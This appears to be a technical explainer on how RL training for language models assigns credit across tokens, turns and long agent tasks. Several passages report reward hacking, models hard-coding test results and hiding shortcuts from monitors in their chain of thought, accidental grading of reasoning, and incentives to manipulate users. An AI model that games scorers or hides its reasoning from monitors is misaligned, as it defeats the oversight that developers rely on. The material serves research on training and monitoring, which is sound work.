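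Liu and colleagues compared GRPO with their correction by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition maths problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Replies grew longer under both methods as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept growing even when the reward was improving more slowly, and the correction prevented this. The correction also made wrong answers on five maths benchmarks much shorter without reducing accuracy.

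Liu and colleagues argue that the bias may partly explain why the replies of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, grew steadily longer during training. Many people had taken that growth as a sign that the model was learning to reflect. Liu and colleagues also saw reply length and reward rise together in a small Llama model, and there too the correction held length down.

The bias is also easy to introduce by accident. The PPO formula doesn't divide by reply length, but Liu and colleagues found that all five open-source implementations they checked did. They suspect that developers carried the division over from pretraining code, where it is harmless because every sequence has the same length.

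*RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a model trained on both correct and incorrect responses wrote longer outputs than one trained only on correct responses, as the explanation predicts. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on only right answers with training on only wrong ones, and found the same performance trends after removing the length-normalisation bias. Length normalisation therefore has a clearer effect on how long a model's answers are than on how often they are right.

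Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the group's standard deviation. That division gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions, which *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, calls a difficulty bias. If one reply in sixteen is right, its advantage is 0.94 without the division and 3.87 with it. If half are right, each right reply has an advantage of 0.5 without the division and 1 with it.

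### When a reply reaches the length limit

Every run sets a maximum length, and a reply that reaches it is cut off mid-sentence. The scorer then finds no final answer, even if the reasoning was on course to produce a correct one. The code can score the reply as a failure, drop it from the loss, or apply a penalty that grows as the reply approaches the limit.

Scoring it as a failure rewards the model for finishing. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open reasoning models, splits the average reward into two factors:

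average reward = share of replies that finish × accuracy of those that finish

Training can raise the average reward while finished replies become less accurate. If 60% of replies finish and half of those are right, the average is 0.30, but if 90% finish and 40% of those are right, it is 0.36. Skywork saw this happen with a limit of 8,000 tokens, which initially cut off about 40% of replies. Over the first 100 steps, the reward rose mainly because more replies finished, while the accuracy of finished replies fell sharply before starting to recover.

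This may be what the designer wants. After that stage, the Skywork model scored about as well as its starting model when both were allowed 32,000 tokens, but its average reply had shrunk from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400. When the developers later raised the limit, replies grew again and accuracy improved. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) reports a 71% improvement in token efficiency from simply training with a limit of 8,192 tokens. However, the limit cut off over 75% of replies to problems from AIME, a hard American school competition, but only 15% on an easier benchmark. The same rule therefore penalizes long reasoning even where a problem needs it.

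Dropping unfinished replies from the loss avoids that penalty but creates a different incentive. The usual method is to set their advantages to zero. Skywork tried two versions, which differ in whether the unfinished replies still count towards the group's mean and standard deviation. Suppose a group has one right answer, one wrong answer and two unfinished replies, with scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0.

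| Treatment of unfinished replies | Right | Wrong | Each unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score as failures | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Drop, but keep in the group's average | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0 |
| Drop, and leave out of the average | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0 |

In both versions with dropping, an unfinished reply does better than a wrong one. A model that is likely to get a problem wrong can therefore avoid the penalty by writing until it reaches the length limit.

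The group's average advantage also matters. If the four replies are equally likely, the update changes each one's probability according to how far its advantage is from that average. In the middle row the average is +0.29, so unfinished replies, with an advantage of zero, still become less likely, at half the rate in the first row. In the last row the average is zero, so the update doesn't make them less likely. When wrong answers are common, the update can even shift some of their probability to unfinished replies.

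Skywork's results fit this arithmetic. When the code left unfinished replies out of the average, the share of unfinished replies rose steadily and overall training accuracy fell, although finished replies became more accurate. Skywork calls this "a form of reward hacking", meaning that the model raised what the training measured without doing the task better. Keeping unfinished replies in the average gave results between those of the other two set-ups. With room for 32,000 tokens, all three models had the same accuracy. Skywork's final recipe scored unfinished replies as failures.

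### DAPO's gradual penalty

DAPO's authors came to a more favourable view of dropping. They argue that scoring unfinished replies as failures adds noise, because it can punish sound reasoning for its length alone, and they found that dropping these replies made training more stable and more accurate. They then added a gradual penalty. In their runs it started at 16,384 tokens and reached its maximum at the limit of 20,480:

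penalty = (16,384 − length) ÷ 4,096

A correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns −1, and the code adds the penalty to that score. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens therefore earns 0.5, and a wrong one of the same length earns −1.5. The penalty encourages the model to finish before the limit, but a long correct answer still scores more than a short wrong one. The penalty applies only near the limit, so a correct answer of 12,000 tokens scores the same as one of 16,000.

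The DAPO team trained Qwen2.5-32B and added their techniques one at a time. The scores are percentages on the 2024 AIME, averaged over 32 attempts.

| Change, added to those above it | Score |
|---|---|
| Original GRPO | 30 |
| Drop unfinished replies | 36 |
| Allow larger increases for unlikely tokens | 38 |
| Gradual length penalty | 41 |
| Give every token equal weight | 42 |
| Skip questions that every reply gets right or every reply gets wrong | 50 |

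The two changes to the handling of long replies account for 9 of the 20 points, although each gain may depend on the order in which the team added the changes. Equal token weights added only one point, but the team kept them because they made training more stable. The original rule had penalised very long replies full of gibberish or repetition too little, and both reply length and randomness had grown.

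Later studies suggest that the benefit of dropping cut-off replies depends on the length limit. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) found that dropping them helped at 8,000 tokens, where penalising them added a lot of noise. At 32,000 tokens, the model did better without dropping and wrote more concisely. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) found that dropping helped on short and medium-length reasoning but did little for long reasoning. With a limit of 20,000 tokens, it made replies longer. As training went on, a growing share of the cut-off replies was endless repetition, which dropping leaves unpenalised.

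*Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) tried a narrower rule for coding models. It drops a set proportion of the replies that hit the length limit, aren't judged incorrect, and don't end with the same 128 tokens twice in a row. Dropping 30% of these replies made outputs lengthen about as fast as dropping all of them. Dropping a larger proportion made performance peak sooner and at a lower level.

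Skywork and AceReason reach different conclusions even at 8,000 tokens, so these results don't settle which rule is best. They do show that dropping cut-off replies affects training. It removes an unfair penalty if most of those replies contain good reasoning, or a useful penalty if most are loops.

### What a loss mask leaves in place

A transcript can contain text that the model did not write, such as search results or error messages from a tool. Developers normally use a loss mask to exclude these tokens from the update. Without the mask, the update would train the model on search results as if it had written them, so a good final score could teach it to make up results instead of searching.

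The mask removes only the terms for the skipped tokens. The search request still gets credit for an answer that the results made possible, because the request still affects the score through the results and the answer.

A mask can also interact with length normalisation. Suppose a failed attempt contains 100 tokens that the model wrote and 900 tokens of tool output. If the code divides by the 100 tokens that receive an update, each gets a push of −0.01. If it divides by all 1,000, each gets only −0.001, so training would favour failed attempts that print large files, even though the mask works correctly.

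### Spillover between reasoning and answer

Masks can also separate two parts of the model's own text. A reasoning model writes out its working, often called its chain of thought, before it answers. Developers read this working for signs of misbehaviour, and penalising its content could teach the model to hide those signs. One precaution is to show the scorer only the answer.

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori et al., 2025) shows that this precaution can fail in two ways. The first arises because the answer depends on the reasoning. Suppose a coding model sometimes passes its tests by hard-coding the expected results, and a monitor subtracts points if the final message reveals this. Reasoning that openly plans the hard-coding tends to lead to a message that mentions it, while vaguer reasoning tends to lead to a message that avoids the penalty. If every token gets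 the same multiplier, the penalty makes the open reasoning less likely, even though the monitor never read it.

The other route is through the shared weights that produce both the reasoning and the answer. A model that learns to make its answers look harmless may start to write harmless-looking reasoning too. This can happen even if the reasoning gets no credit for its effect on the answer, because the update to the answer tokens changes the same weights.

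Drori and colleagues propose a remedy for each route. To deal with the answer's dependence on the reasoning, they send the penalty only to the answer tokens:

- reasoning tokens: advantage from the task reward
- answer tokens: advantage from the task reward minus the penalty

The second remedy deals with shared weights by using one model for the reasoning and another for the answer. Both remedies gave a better combination of readable reasoning and task performance than ordinary training. A loss mask or a separate advantage can replace the first remedy but not the second, because it controls which tokens receive an update, not how far the update generalizes.

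### When the scorer sees the reasoning

The precaution also fails if the reasoning still reaches the scorer. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which the scoring put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the main passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

During training, words associated with taking shortcuts to a high score became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from the scorer's view, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which supports the view that pressure on the reasoning caused the decline.

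The figures suggest that the model changed its wording more than its behaviour. If the 26% rise reflects the change in the number of shortcuts, unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only about 10%. If reasoning that mentioned shortcuts scored worse, the model could avoid the lower score by taking fewer shortcuts or by mentioning them less, but only the second option let it keep the reward from the shortcuts.

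Scorers have also seen the reasoning by mistake in training runs for released models. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, graders in some of OpenAI's runs had access to the reasoning. OpenAI discovered this when it built a system to detect the problem and scanned its earlier runs. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error at Anthropic that exposed about 8% of the reasoning to the reward function for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The error went unnoticed for a long time. An earlier error affected far fewer Opus 4.6 episodes.

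OpenAI found no clear sign that its models' reasoning had become harder to monitor, but could not rule out effects that are hard to measure. This is compatible with Google's result, because a grader that can read the reasoning does damage only to the extent that its score depends on what the reasoning reveals.

Length rules can affect a model's reasoning even if no grader reads it. The limits in Skywork and DAPO count every token the model writes, including its reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, lists length penalties among the factors that may make reasoning harder to monitor, because they reward the model for compressing it.

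### A separately scored confession

OpenAI has also tried asking the model for an honest account after its answer, instead of relying on the reasoning before it. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar, Chen and colleagues trained GPT-5 Thinking to write a confession, a report on whether its answer followed its instructions. A grader scores the confession only for honesty, and that score does not affect the reward for the answer.

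The separation is meant to keep honesty from lowering the model's reward. If an admitted shortcut reduced the answer's reward, and that reward applied to the whole transcript, the update would make the admission less likely along with the shortcut. The honesty score must also not reach the answer tokens. The answer comes first and affects what there is to confess, so training could otherwise favour answers that are easy to confess to. Unlike the answer in Drori and colleagues' setting, the confession comes last, so no penalty on later text can reach it.

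Averaged over tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of cases. Training made its confessions only modestly more honest. The method assumes that admitting misbehaviour is an easier way to earn the honesty score than covering it up. Whether that is true depends on how well the grader can detect a false report. The same weights produce both the answer and the confession, so scoring them separately can't guarantee that training on one leaves the other unchanged.

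### Lines of code to check

- **The denominator of the loss.** Find out whether it is the reply's own length, a total or a constant, and whether it counts tokens that the mask skips.
- **The branch for unfinished replies.** Look up the score they get, whether the code sets their advantage to zero, and whether they still count in the group's average.
- **The length penalty.** Note where it starts and whether it counts the reasoning.
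- **The loss mask.** Print it beside a real transcript that includes tool calls.
- **The text sent to each grader.** Save some examples and search them for reasoning that the grader should not see.
- **The multiplier on each token.** If there are several scores, print which ones reach the reasoning, the answer and any report that follows.

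## Multi-turn conversations

When each reply is its own episode, the episode ends before the user's next message. If the episode covers a whole conversation, a reply can get credit for how the user responds and for the later replies that response makes possible. The amount of credit depends on how the code combines the scores and on where the user's messages come from.

### A clarifying question under three scoring rules

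Suppose a customer tells a support chatbot that their router keeps dropping out. The chatbot can guess at a fix or ask which model the router is. Asking scores 0.2 lower than guessing on the current turn, because asking doesn't solve the problem yet, but it raises the next turn's score by 0.6. The table shows how asking changes the multiplier on each reply in a two-turn conversation.

| Scores in each reply's multiplier | The question | The next reply |
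|---|---|---|
| The reply's own score | −0.2 | +0.6 |
| The reply's own score and all later ones | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| One final score, equal to the sum of both turns | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| One final score for the last reply only | +0.6 | +0.6 |

In the earlier example of a vague question, training favours guessing if the code scores each turn alone, but favours asking for clarification if it adds the scores of later turns. It favours guessing again if the code discounts the next turn's score to less than a third of its value. A shared final score also encourages asking, but it gives every other reply in the conversation the same multiplier, including any careless ones.

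*When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) describes a test in which a shopper mentions an item that could be one of several, and the assistant either names one or asks about an attribute such as brand or price. A question earns −0.1, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns −1. With two candidates, guessing earns 0 on average, while asking one question that identifies the item and then naming it earns 0.9 in total. If training scored each turn alone, every question would earn −0.1. If it scored the whole episode, a question would increase the expected reward whenever it raised the chance of a right answer by more than 5 percentage points.

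Two-thirds of the real training episodes needed no question, so the assistant also had to learn when not to ask. Khebour and Krishnaswamy froze the language model and trained a separate component to choose between the language model's proposed question and its proposed answer. This produced the right number of questions more consistently than training the language model itself with GRPO.

### The user has to be able to respond

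The question receives its 0.6 only if the window is long and the customer's next message depends on what the chatbot wrote.

The easiest source of user messages is a log of old conversations. If the code feeds in the recorded messages regardless of what the chatbot writes, the customer never answers the chatbot's question. Asking the question still lowers the score by 0.2, and the next score doesn't rise to make up for it. A causal influence diagram of this setup has no arrow from the chatbot's reply to the user's next message.

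A reply can still affect later scores because the chatbot takes it as input when writing later replies. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) includes an experiment with user questions fixed in advance, so no gain could come from influencing the user. Training every turn on the conversation's final score gave win rates of 82.8% and 79.6% on two datasets, compared with 80.2% and 73.4% for training only the last turn.

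Training on logged conversations can reward a reply for its influence on the user if it reinforces the recorded replies themselves, because the user actually responded to them. For example, *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) describes training for customer conversations in which the reward can depend on the customer's next message and may come only when the customer buys something or their problem is resolved.

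### Simulated users

Most multi-turn training uses a second language model to play the user. This simulated user's messages depend on what the chatbot says, so training credits the chatbot for whatever influences the simulator, even if it would not influence a person.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, measured the difference this makes. They trained copies of one small assistant with the same judges and algorithm, changing only the simulator. One simulator was a language model instructed to role-play a user, and the other was the same model fine-tuned on real users' messages. In the table, the first two columns of numbers are judges' scores out of 100, and the last comes from a study in which 283 people used the assistants for writing tasks.

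| Assistant | With the role-playing simulator | With the fine-tuned simulator | Win rate over the initial assistant, with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| After training with the role-playing simulator | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| After training with the fine-tuned simulator | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

Training with the role-playing simulator raised the score by 20 points with that simulator but produced no detectable improvement with people. A larger role-playing model didn't significantly help, but a larger fine-tuned simulator did.

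*LOGIGEN* (2026) calls the underlying problem "user-simulator hacking". When the simulator gave nearly the same response every time, the agent's training reward stayed high while its performance with a different simulator fell. A simulator with more varied responses reduced the problem.

Simulators can also be too helpful. In Phan, Huynh and colleagues' *MIMESIS* (2026), the same agent completed 63.6% of its tasks with real users but 82.4% to 84.4% with leading commercial models playing the user. Asking a question earns less when fewer customers can answer it. If only half of customers could name their router, asking would earn −0.2 + 0.3 = +0.1 on average, and if only a third could, it would earn nothing on average. A simulator that always answers would therefore teach the chatbot to ask too often. Phan and colleagues trained a simulator to behave realistically, for example by giving incomplete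 answers. When tested with nine other simulators, agents trained with it outperformed agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user.

Scores with a simulated user can also be too low. *UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested its models on two guessing games, and they did better with people than with GPT-4o as the user. GPT-4o tended to answer only yes, no or maybe, while people offered hints.

A model has the most direct incentive to influence the simulated user when that user's state is the score. *EIBench* (2026) trains models to manage a user's emotions and uses changes in the simulated user's emotional state as the reward for each turn.

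### Live users

Training with live users removes the gap between simulator and person, but it credits whatever influences real people, including any manipulation that raises the score. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) trained models on a fixed dataset of real users' conversations. It proposes an online loop as the next step, in which a deployed model keeps learning from its own conversations. Even then, training would not credit effects that outlast the conversation, for instance through the user's memory.

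Live users also make it harder to compare replies, because they remember the first reply when they read the second. A simulator can return to the same point in the conversation for each reply.

### CollabLLM: scoring a reply by simulated futures

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, use such a simulator to score each reply by what follows it. GPT-4o-mini plays the user and continues the conversation with the model for up to w further turns. The reply's "multiturn-aware reward" is the average, over these continuations, of

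task success − length penalty + engagement rating

Task success is measured by comparing the final product with a reference, for example by running tests on code. The length penalty grows with the amount of text the user has to read and write. A language model supplies the engagement rating. Setting w to 0 rewards only the immediate reply.

In one case, a user wanted a function to split a text file into tokens. One reply gave code, but the code also removed common words, which the user hadn't asked for. Another reply first asked about the user's preferences. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the code. Both replies scored zero on task success alone, since the code was wrong and the question contained no solution. With w at 2 or 3, the question scored much higher. In a comparison on document writing, looking ahead worked better than immediate rewards, and the researchers recommend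 w = 2 to balance results and cost.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B on three tasks. The document score, BLEU, measures overlap with a target text.

| Model | Documents (BLEU) | Code passing tests | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Original, with instructions to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| CollabLLM (online version) | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% |

In a study with 201 people writing documents, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time spent by 10.4%.

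The version trained on coding help also asked more unnecessary questions. On a separate question-answering test, it asked for clarification on 28% of clear questions, up from 10% for the original model, and on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%.

### Preferences between conversations

Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) extended human-feedback methods beyond the single turn in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*. They point out that a rater can't tell whether asking the user a question is better than answering without seeing how the user reacts, so they collected preferences between whole conversations.

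In their main test, a model taught a topic to a simulated student, and Gemini Ultra was the judge. For comparison, they trained another teacher on preferences between single replies, with the judge estimating each reply's effect on the whole conversation. With models of 3 billion weights, the judge preferred the teacher trained on whole conversations 82% of the time. A new algorithm, which compares the current model's conversations with one another instead of learning a fixed reward, raised this to 95%. With models of 770 million weights, the figures were 55% and 72%.

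A shorter window can be enough for a clarifying question. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, collected "double-turn preferences", in which a question is judged by the turn that follows it. These worked better than ordinary single-turn preferences.

A preference between two whole conversations doesn't show which turn made the difference. REFUEL, the method that Gao and colleagues introduced, isolates one turn. It picks a turn at random, samples two replies to the same history, and lets the model and a simulated user finish both conversations. On average, the difference between the final scores equals the difference in what the two replies lead to. Training then fits the model so that

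change in log(probability of reply A ÷ probability of reply B) = η × (A's final score − B's final score)

where η sets the size of the step. In the router example, asking leads to a total 0.4 higher than guessing. With η at 1, one round of training would multiply the odds of asking over guessing by e^0.4, or about 1.5.

In conversations of up to five turns, with Llama-3.1-70B simulating the user, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with REFUEL beat its starting version 56.6% of the time, averaged over turns. The best method that trained only on the last turn reached 54.2%. REFUEL's advantage here is modest, and on the first turn several simpler methods did as well or better.

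### Dividing the credit among turns

More recent work tries to give each turn its own credit without running a separate comparison for each. *MICA* (2026) notes that comparing several replies at every turn would require a number of samples that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation.

Qian and colleagues used GRPO to compare simple rules for rewarding turns, on eight tasks with simulated users. Training collapsed when each turn received only its own reward. In a game where the model had to guess what the user was thinking of, for instance, clarifying questions earned no reward even though they narrowed down the answer. The best rule gave all turns equal credit and weighted early progress more heavily when scoring the conversation. It averaged 0.565 with an 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.508 when the conversation's score was a plain sum. Passing later rewards back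 to each turn gave 0.554.

Those results suggest that dividing the credit by turn adds little, but the rules were crude. None could tell an insightful question from an irrelevant one if both earned zero. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, got better results by learning the division. A second model learns to predict the final score as a total of contributions from the turns. If turn k's contribution is cₖ, then

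reward for turn k = final score × e^(cₖ/η) ÷ Σⱼ e^(cⱼ/η)

Here η controls how evenly the turns share the score. A very small η gives all of it to one turn, and a very large η divides it equally. The table shows the results for a 3-billion-weight model trained with GRPO.

| Division of the final score | Maths tutoring (accuracy) | Documents (BLEU) | Medical advice (diagnosis score) |
|---|---|---|---|
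| Every turn gets the whole score | 26.4 | 39.3 | 66.4 |
| Random shares, equal on average | 26.6 | 38.5 | 62.0 |
| Shares set by a language-model judge | 30.6 | 42.5 | 63.1 |
| Learned shares | 31.1 | 42.8 | 71.7 |

In 32 conversations, the learned shares matched human experts' choice of the best or worst turn in 48 of 64 cases, compared with 16 expected by chance.

Dividing a fixed total among turns can give a question less reward than a guess even when asking leads to a higher final score, so a designer should check for this. Suppose guessing ends the router conversation after one turn with a score of 0.6, while asking takes two turns and ends with 0.8. An equal division gives the question only 0.4. The question earns more than the guess only if it gets more than 75% of the 0.8.

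Other methods from 2026 combine several kinds of credit. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewards each question for how well it draws out the missing fact, and uses a bonus at the end to teach the model when to ask. *MICA*, which deals with emotional support, combines each turn's immediate reward with the rewards that follow it. *VETTA* (2026) estimates the value of each turn and of each token within it, and uses both estimates in the same update.

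### What a longer window makes profitable

When later turns count towards the reward, training can reward other behaviours besides asking questions. A tutor can get a higher reward by withholding an answer until the student has tried the problem, and a sales agent can do so by withholding its best price. Shani and colleagues describe a seller whose opening price looks too high by itself but helps to raise the final sale price.

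Training can also reward a model for spreading an answer over several turns. If the return is the sum of the scores for each turn, an answer spread over three turns that score 0.5 each has a return of 1.5, while a complete answer in one turn that scores 0.9 has a return of only 0.9. Averaging the scores removes this particular incentive, and a length penalty like CollabLLM's weakens it.

A chatbot can also gain by steering the user towards messages that are easy to answer well, such as simple questions.

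## Long agent tasks: time limits, discounting and learned values

An agent that repairs software or researches a question may take hundreds or thousands of steps, each consisting of some reasoning followed by an action such as a search or a command. Developers usually call the whole task one episode, but the scored window for a given step can be much shorter, because discounting shrinks distant rewards and some training code leaves early steps out of the update. The window can also extend past the end of the episode, because a learned forecast can include effects that would come after the run stops.

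### Discounting over hundreds of steps

Over a long task, a discount factor γ slightly below 1 greatly reduces how much later rewards count. The table shows the fraction of a reward that remains after discounting.

| γ per step | 10 steps away | 100 steps away | 500 steps away | 5,000 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 0.7% | almost nothing |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 61% | 0.7% |
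| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Suppose a programming agent can write a test that lowers its immediate reward by 0.01 but raises its final reward, 500 steps later, by 0.3. If γ is 0.99, the later gain is discounted to 0.002, so training discourages writing the test. If γ is 0.999, the gain is discounted to 0.18, so training encourages it.

The effect of discounting also depends on what the code counts as a step. If γ is 0.99 and applies to every token, and each action takes 200 tokens, a reward that arrives one action later is discounted to 13% of its value, and one that arrives three actions later to 0.2%. An agent trained this way would get almost no credit for early work that leads to a reward several actions later.

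Some developers discount for a different reason, which is to make agents faster. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) describes an agent that answers hard questions by searching the web, in 23 reasoning steps on average. If the answer is correct, step i of a run with T steps earns

final reward × γ^(T − i)

With a discount factor γ of 0.95, the first step gets a credit of 0.38 in a correct run of 20 steps but 0.08 in a correct run of 50. Training therefore favours early steps that lead to a quick answer. Within a long run, discounting also gives the last steps much more credit than the early ones, even if an early search found the decisive page.

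### How a learned value shortens the wait

A value estimate can give an action credit long before the reward arrives. The usual method is generalised advantage estimation, or GAE, which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, developed for simulated robots. It starts from the change in prospects at each step:

δₜ = rₜ + γ·V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

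Here V(sₜ) is the estimated future reward before the step, rₜ is the reward for the step, and V(sₜ₊₁) is the estimate afterwards. If δₜ is positive, the step went better than the estimate had predicted. The advantage adds up this change and the later ones, with shrinking weights:

advantage = δₜ + γλ·δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²·δₜ₊₂ + …

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the averaging length. Changes that come much more than 1/(1 − γλ) steps later count for little. When λ is 1, the intermediate estimates cancel, and the advantage is the actual return minus V(sₜ). When λ is 0, only the first change counts.

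Suppose γ is 1 and λ is 0.95, which gives an averaging length of 20 steps. The programming agent earns 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and writing the test raises its chance of success from 0.4 to 0.6. If the value estimate reflects this, V rises from 0.4 to 0.6 as soon as the test exists, and the agent gets an advantage of +0.2 even though the test won't catch a bug for another 500 steps. If the value estimate doesn't reflect this, V doesn't change until the test catches a bug. By then the weight on that change is 0.95⁵⁰⁰, less than one part in a hundred billion.

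A short averaging length therefore doesn't imply a short scored window. Schulman and colleagues note that a λ below 1 biases the update only if the value estimate is inaccurate. A γ below 1 biases it even with a perfect estimate, because the estimate then predicts discounted rewards. In their walking experiments, they got the best results with γ between 0.99 and 0.995 and λ between 0.96 and 0.99. They found that setting λ to 0 caused too much bias and poor performance.

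Errors in the value estimate V also affect which actions get credit. If V is too high whenever the agent has written a long plan, writing one immediately gets a positive advantage. With a small λ, the later correction, when rewards fall short of what V predicted, has too little weight to cancel that advantage.

### Endings and cut-offs

A training run has to reset the agent at some point, even if the job it is learning has no natural end. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two kinds of time limit. The first is part of the task, as in a contest with a deadline. Nothing after the deadline matters, and the agent should be able to see how much time is left. The second exists only so that training can show the agent more varied situations. In that case, the code should add an estimate of the last state's value, since the agent would have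 earned more reward if the run had continued.

Suppose an agent maintains a company's software indefinitely, but the training code stops each run after four steps. At every step the agent fixes a bug. Compared with a quick patch, a careful fix earns 0.3 less at that step and adds 0.2 to the reward at each of the next two steps, because the code is easier to work with. Without discounting, the return from step 3 is

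r₃ + r₄ + V(state after step 4)

if the code adds a value estimate, and r₃ + r₄ if it doesn't. The table shows how choosing a careful fix changes the return, assuming the estimate is accurate.

| Step | Without a value estimate | With a value estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.3 + 0.2 + 0.2 = +0.1 | +0.1 |
| 2 | −0.3 + 0.2 + 0.2 = +0.1 | +0.1 |
| 3 | −0.3 + 0.2 = −0.1 | −0.3 + 0.2 + 0.2 = +0.1 |
| 4 | −0.3 | −0.3 + 0.2 + 0.2 = +0.1 |

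Without the estimate, the last step gets no credit for the state it leaves behind, and the step before it gets only half. If the agent can tell which step it is on, it would learn to be careful in early steps and careless in late ones. If it can't, the training signals from all four steps affect the same habit, and because they average −0.05, training discourages careful fixes at every step.

Including the estimate extends the scored window past the end of the run, so a designer who wants credit to stop at step 4 should leave the estimate out. The estimate can also credit only the effects it has learned to predict. Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the starting states so that the agent sees what follows from the kinds of state in which runs stop.

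The experiments used small simulated worlds. In one, an agent on a grid had three steps to reach a goal worth 50 or a goal worth 20, and each move reduced its reward by 1. An agent that could see the remaining time went to the nearest goal if it could reach it in time and otherwise stayed still. An agent whose training added an estimate of future reward when the time limit ended an episode headed for the goal worth 50, even from more than three steps away. An ordinary agent, with neither the remaining time nor the estimate, headed for the nearest goal whether or not it had time to reach it.

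In the best-known result, a one-legged hopping robot had a limit of 300 steps and could see how much time was left. It learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, which gained a little distance and would have ended in a fall. Pardo and colleagues call this a "photo finish". When they instead added a value estimate at the point where the time limit cut off each run, a robot trained on runs of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million, or about two hours. They also tested an agent that had to push a cube to one target after another. Training runs lasted 50 steps, usually enough for one target, but the agent with the value estimate did far better than the one without it in tests of 1,000 steps.

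### One score for every step, or one for each

Many language-model agents learn without any value estimate. GRPO gives every step of an attempt the same advantage, so an action's effect on the final score counts in full, however distant it is. But *Cross-Rollout Bellman Closure for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that one number per attempt "cannot distinguish the actions inside it".

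*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) adds a comparison of individual steps. It finds states that several attempts passed through and compares what followed each action there. Say four attempts at a shopping task reach the same page of search results. Two open product A and both score 1. The other two open product B and score 1 and 0. The average is 0.75, so opening A gets +0.25 and opening B gets −0.25 on average. The method combines this with the score for the whole attempt. It improved on GRPO by more than 12% on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and by more than 9% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, with almost no extra computing time.

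The comparison still uses everything that happens after the shared state, so delayed effects keep their credit. The step-level part drops credit and blame for what happened earlier. This can go wrong if attempts reach the same page with different notes in their context. If those with better notes also happen to open A, the comparison credits that click with an advantage that came from taking notes. If only one attempt visits a state, there is nothing to compare it with, so its steps rely on the shared score.

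Designers do not always want more precise credit. The *Kimi k1.5 Technical Report* (2025), on an earlier reasoning model from Moonshot AI, explains why the model was trained without value estimates. If a model makes a mistake halfway through a problem, an accurate value estimate would fall, and the update would discourage the mistake. The report argues that such mistakes are worth exploring as long as the model recovers, because they teach it to find and correct errors. A shared final score credits the mistake and the recovery equally. The report does not test this hypothesis directly, and the argument is more convincing for written reasoning than for an agent whose mistakes can do damage, such as deleting files.

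### Runs that continue across updates

Some attempts take much longer than others, and waiting for the slowest leaves expensive hardware idle. Developers therefore use partial rollouts, in which the system pauses an unfinished attempt, updates the model with the completed ones, and resumes the paused attempt with the new weights. Kimi k1.5 used this for long reasoning. *AgentMath* (2025), which trains a model to solve maths problems with tools, divides attempts by both tokens and tool calls and reports that training ran 2.2 to 2.5 times faster.

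Pausing a long task affects credit differently from cutting it off. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a system that pauses long unfinished tasks and resumes them in the next iteration, but cuts off and penalises responses that exceed a token budget. In *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), which covers a family of Chinese agent models, pausing a task does not give it a final reward or make the unfinished part eligible for training. If the early steps stay in the update, the eventual reward can apply to a step the agent took several model versions earlier.

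The *Kimi k1.5 Technical Report* notes that training can exclude some segments from the loss. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, mentions the same option for older segments in particular. Suppose an agent chooses its overall approach in the first of three segments, and the code trains only on the third. The choice then gets no update of its own, even if it determined the final score.

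Filters that remove old data can have a similar effect. *TeleChat to Xing4* describes an optional filter that discards a whole group of attempts if any of them contains text from a version of the model that is too old. The longest attempts are the most likely to contain such text, so a strict filter would tend to remove credit for the effects that take longest to appear.

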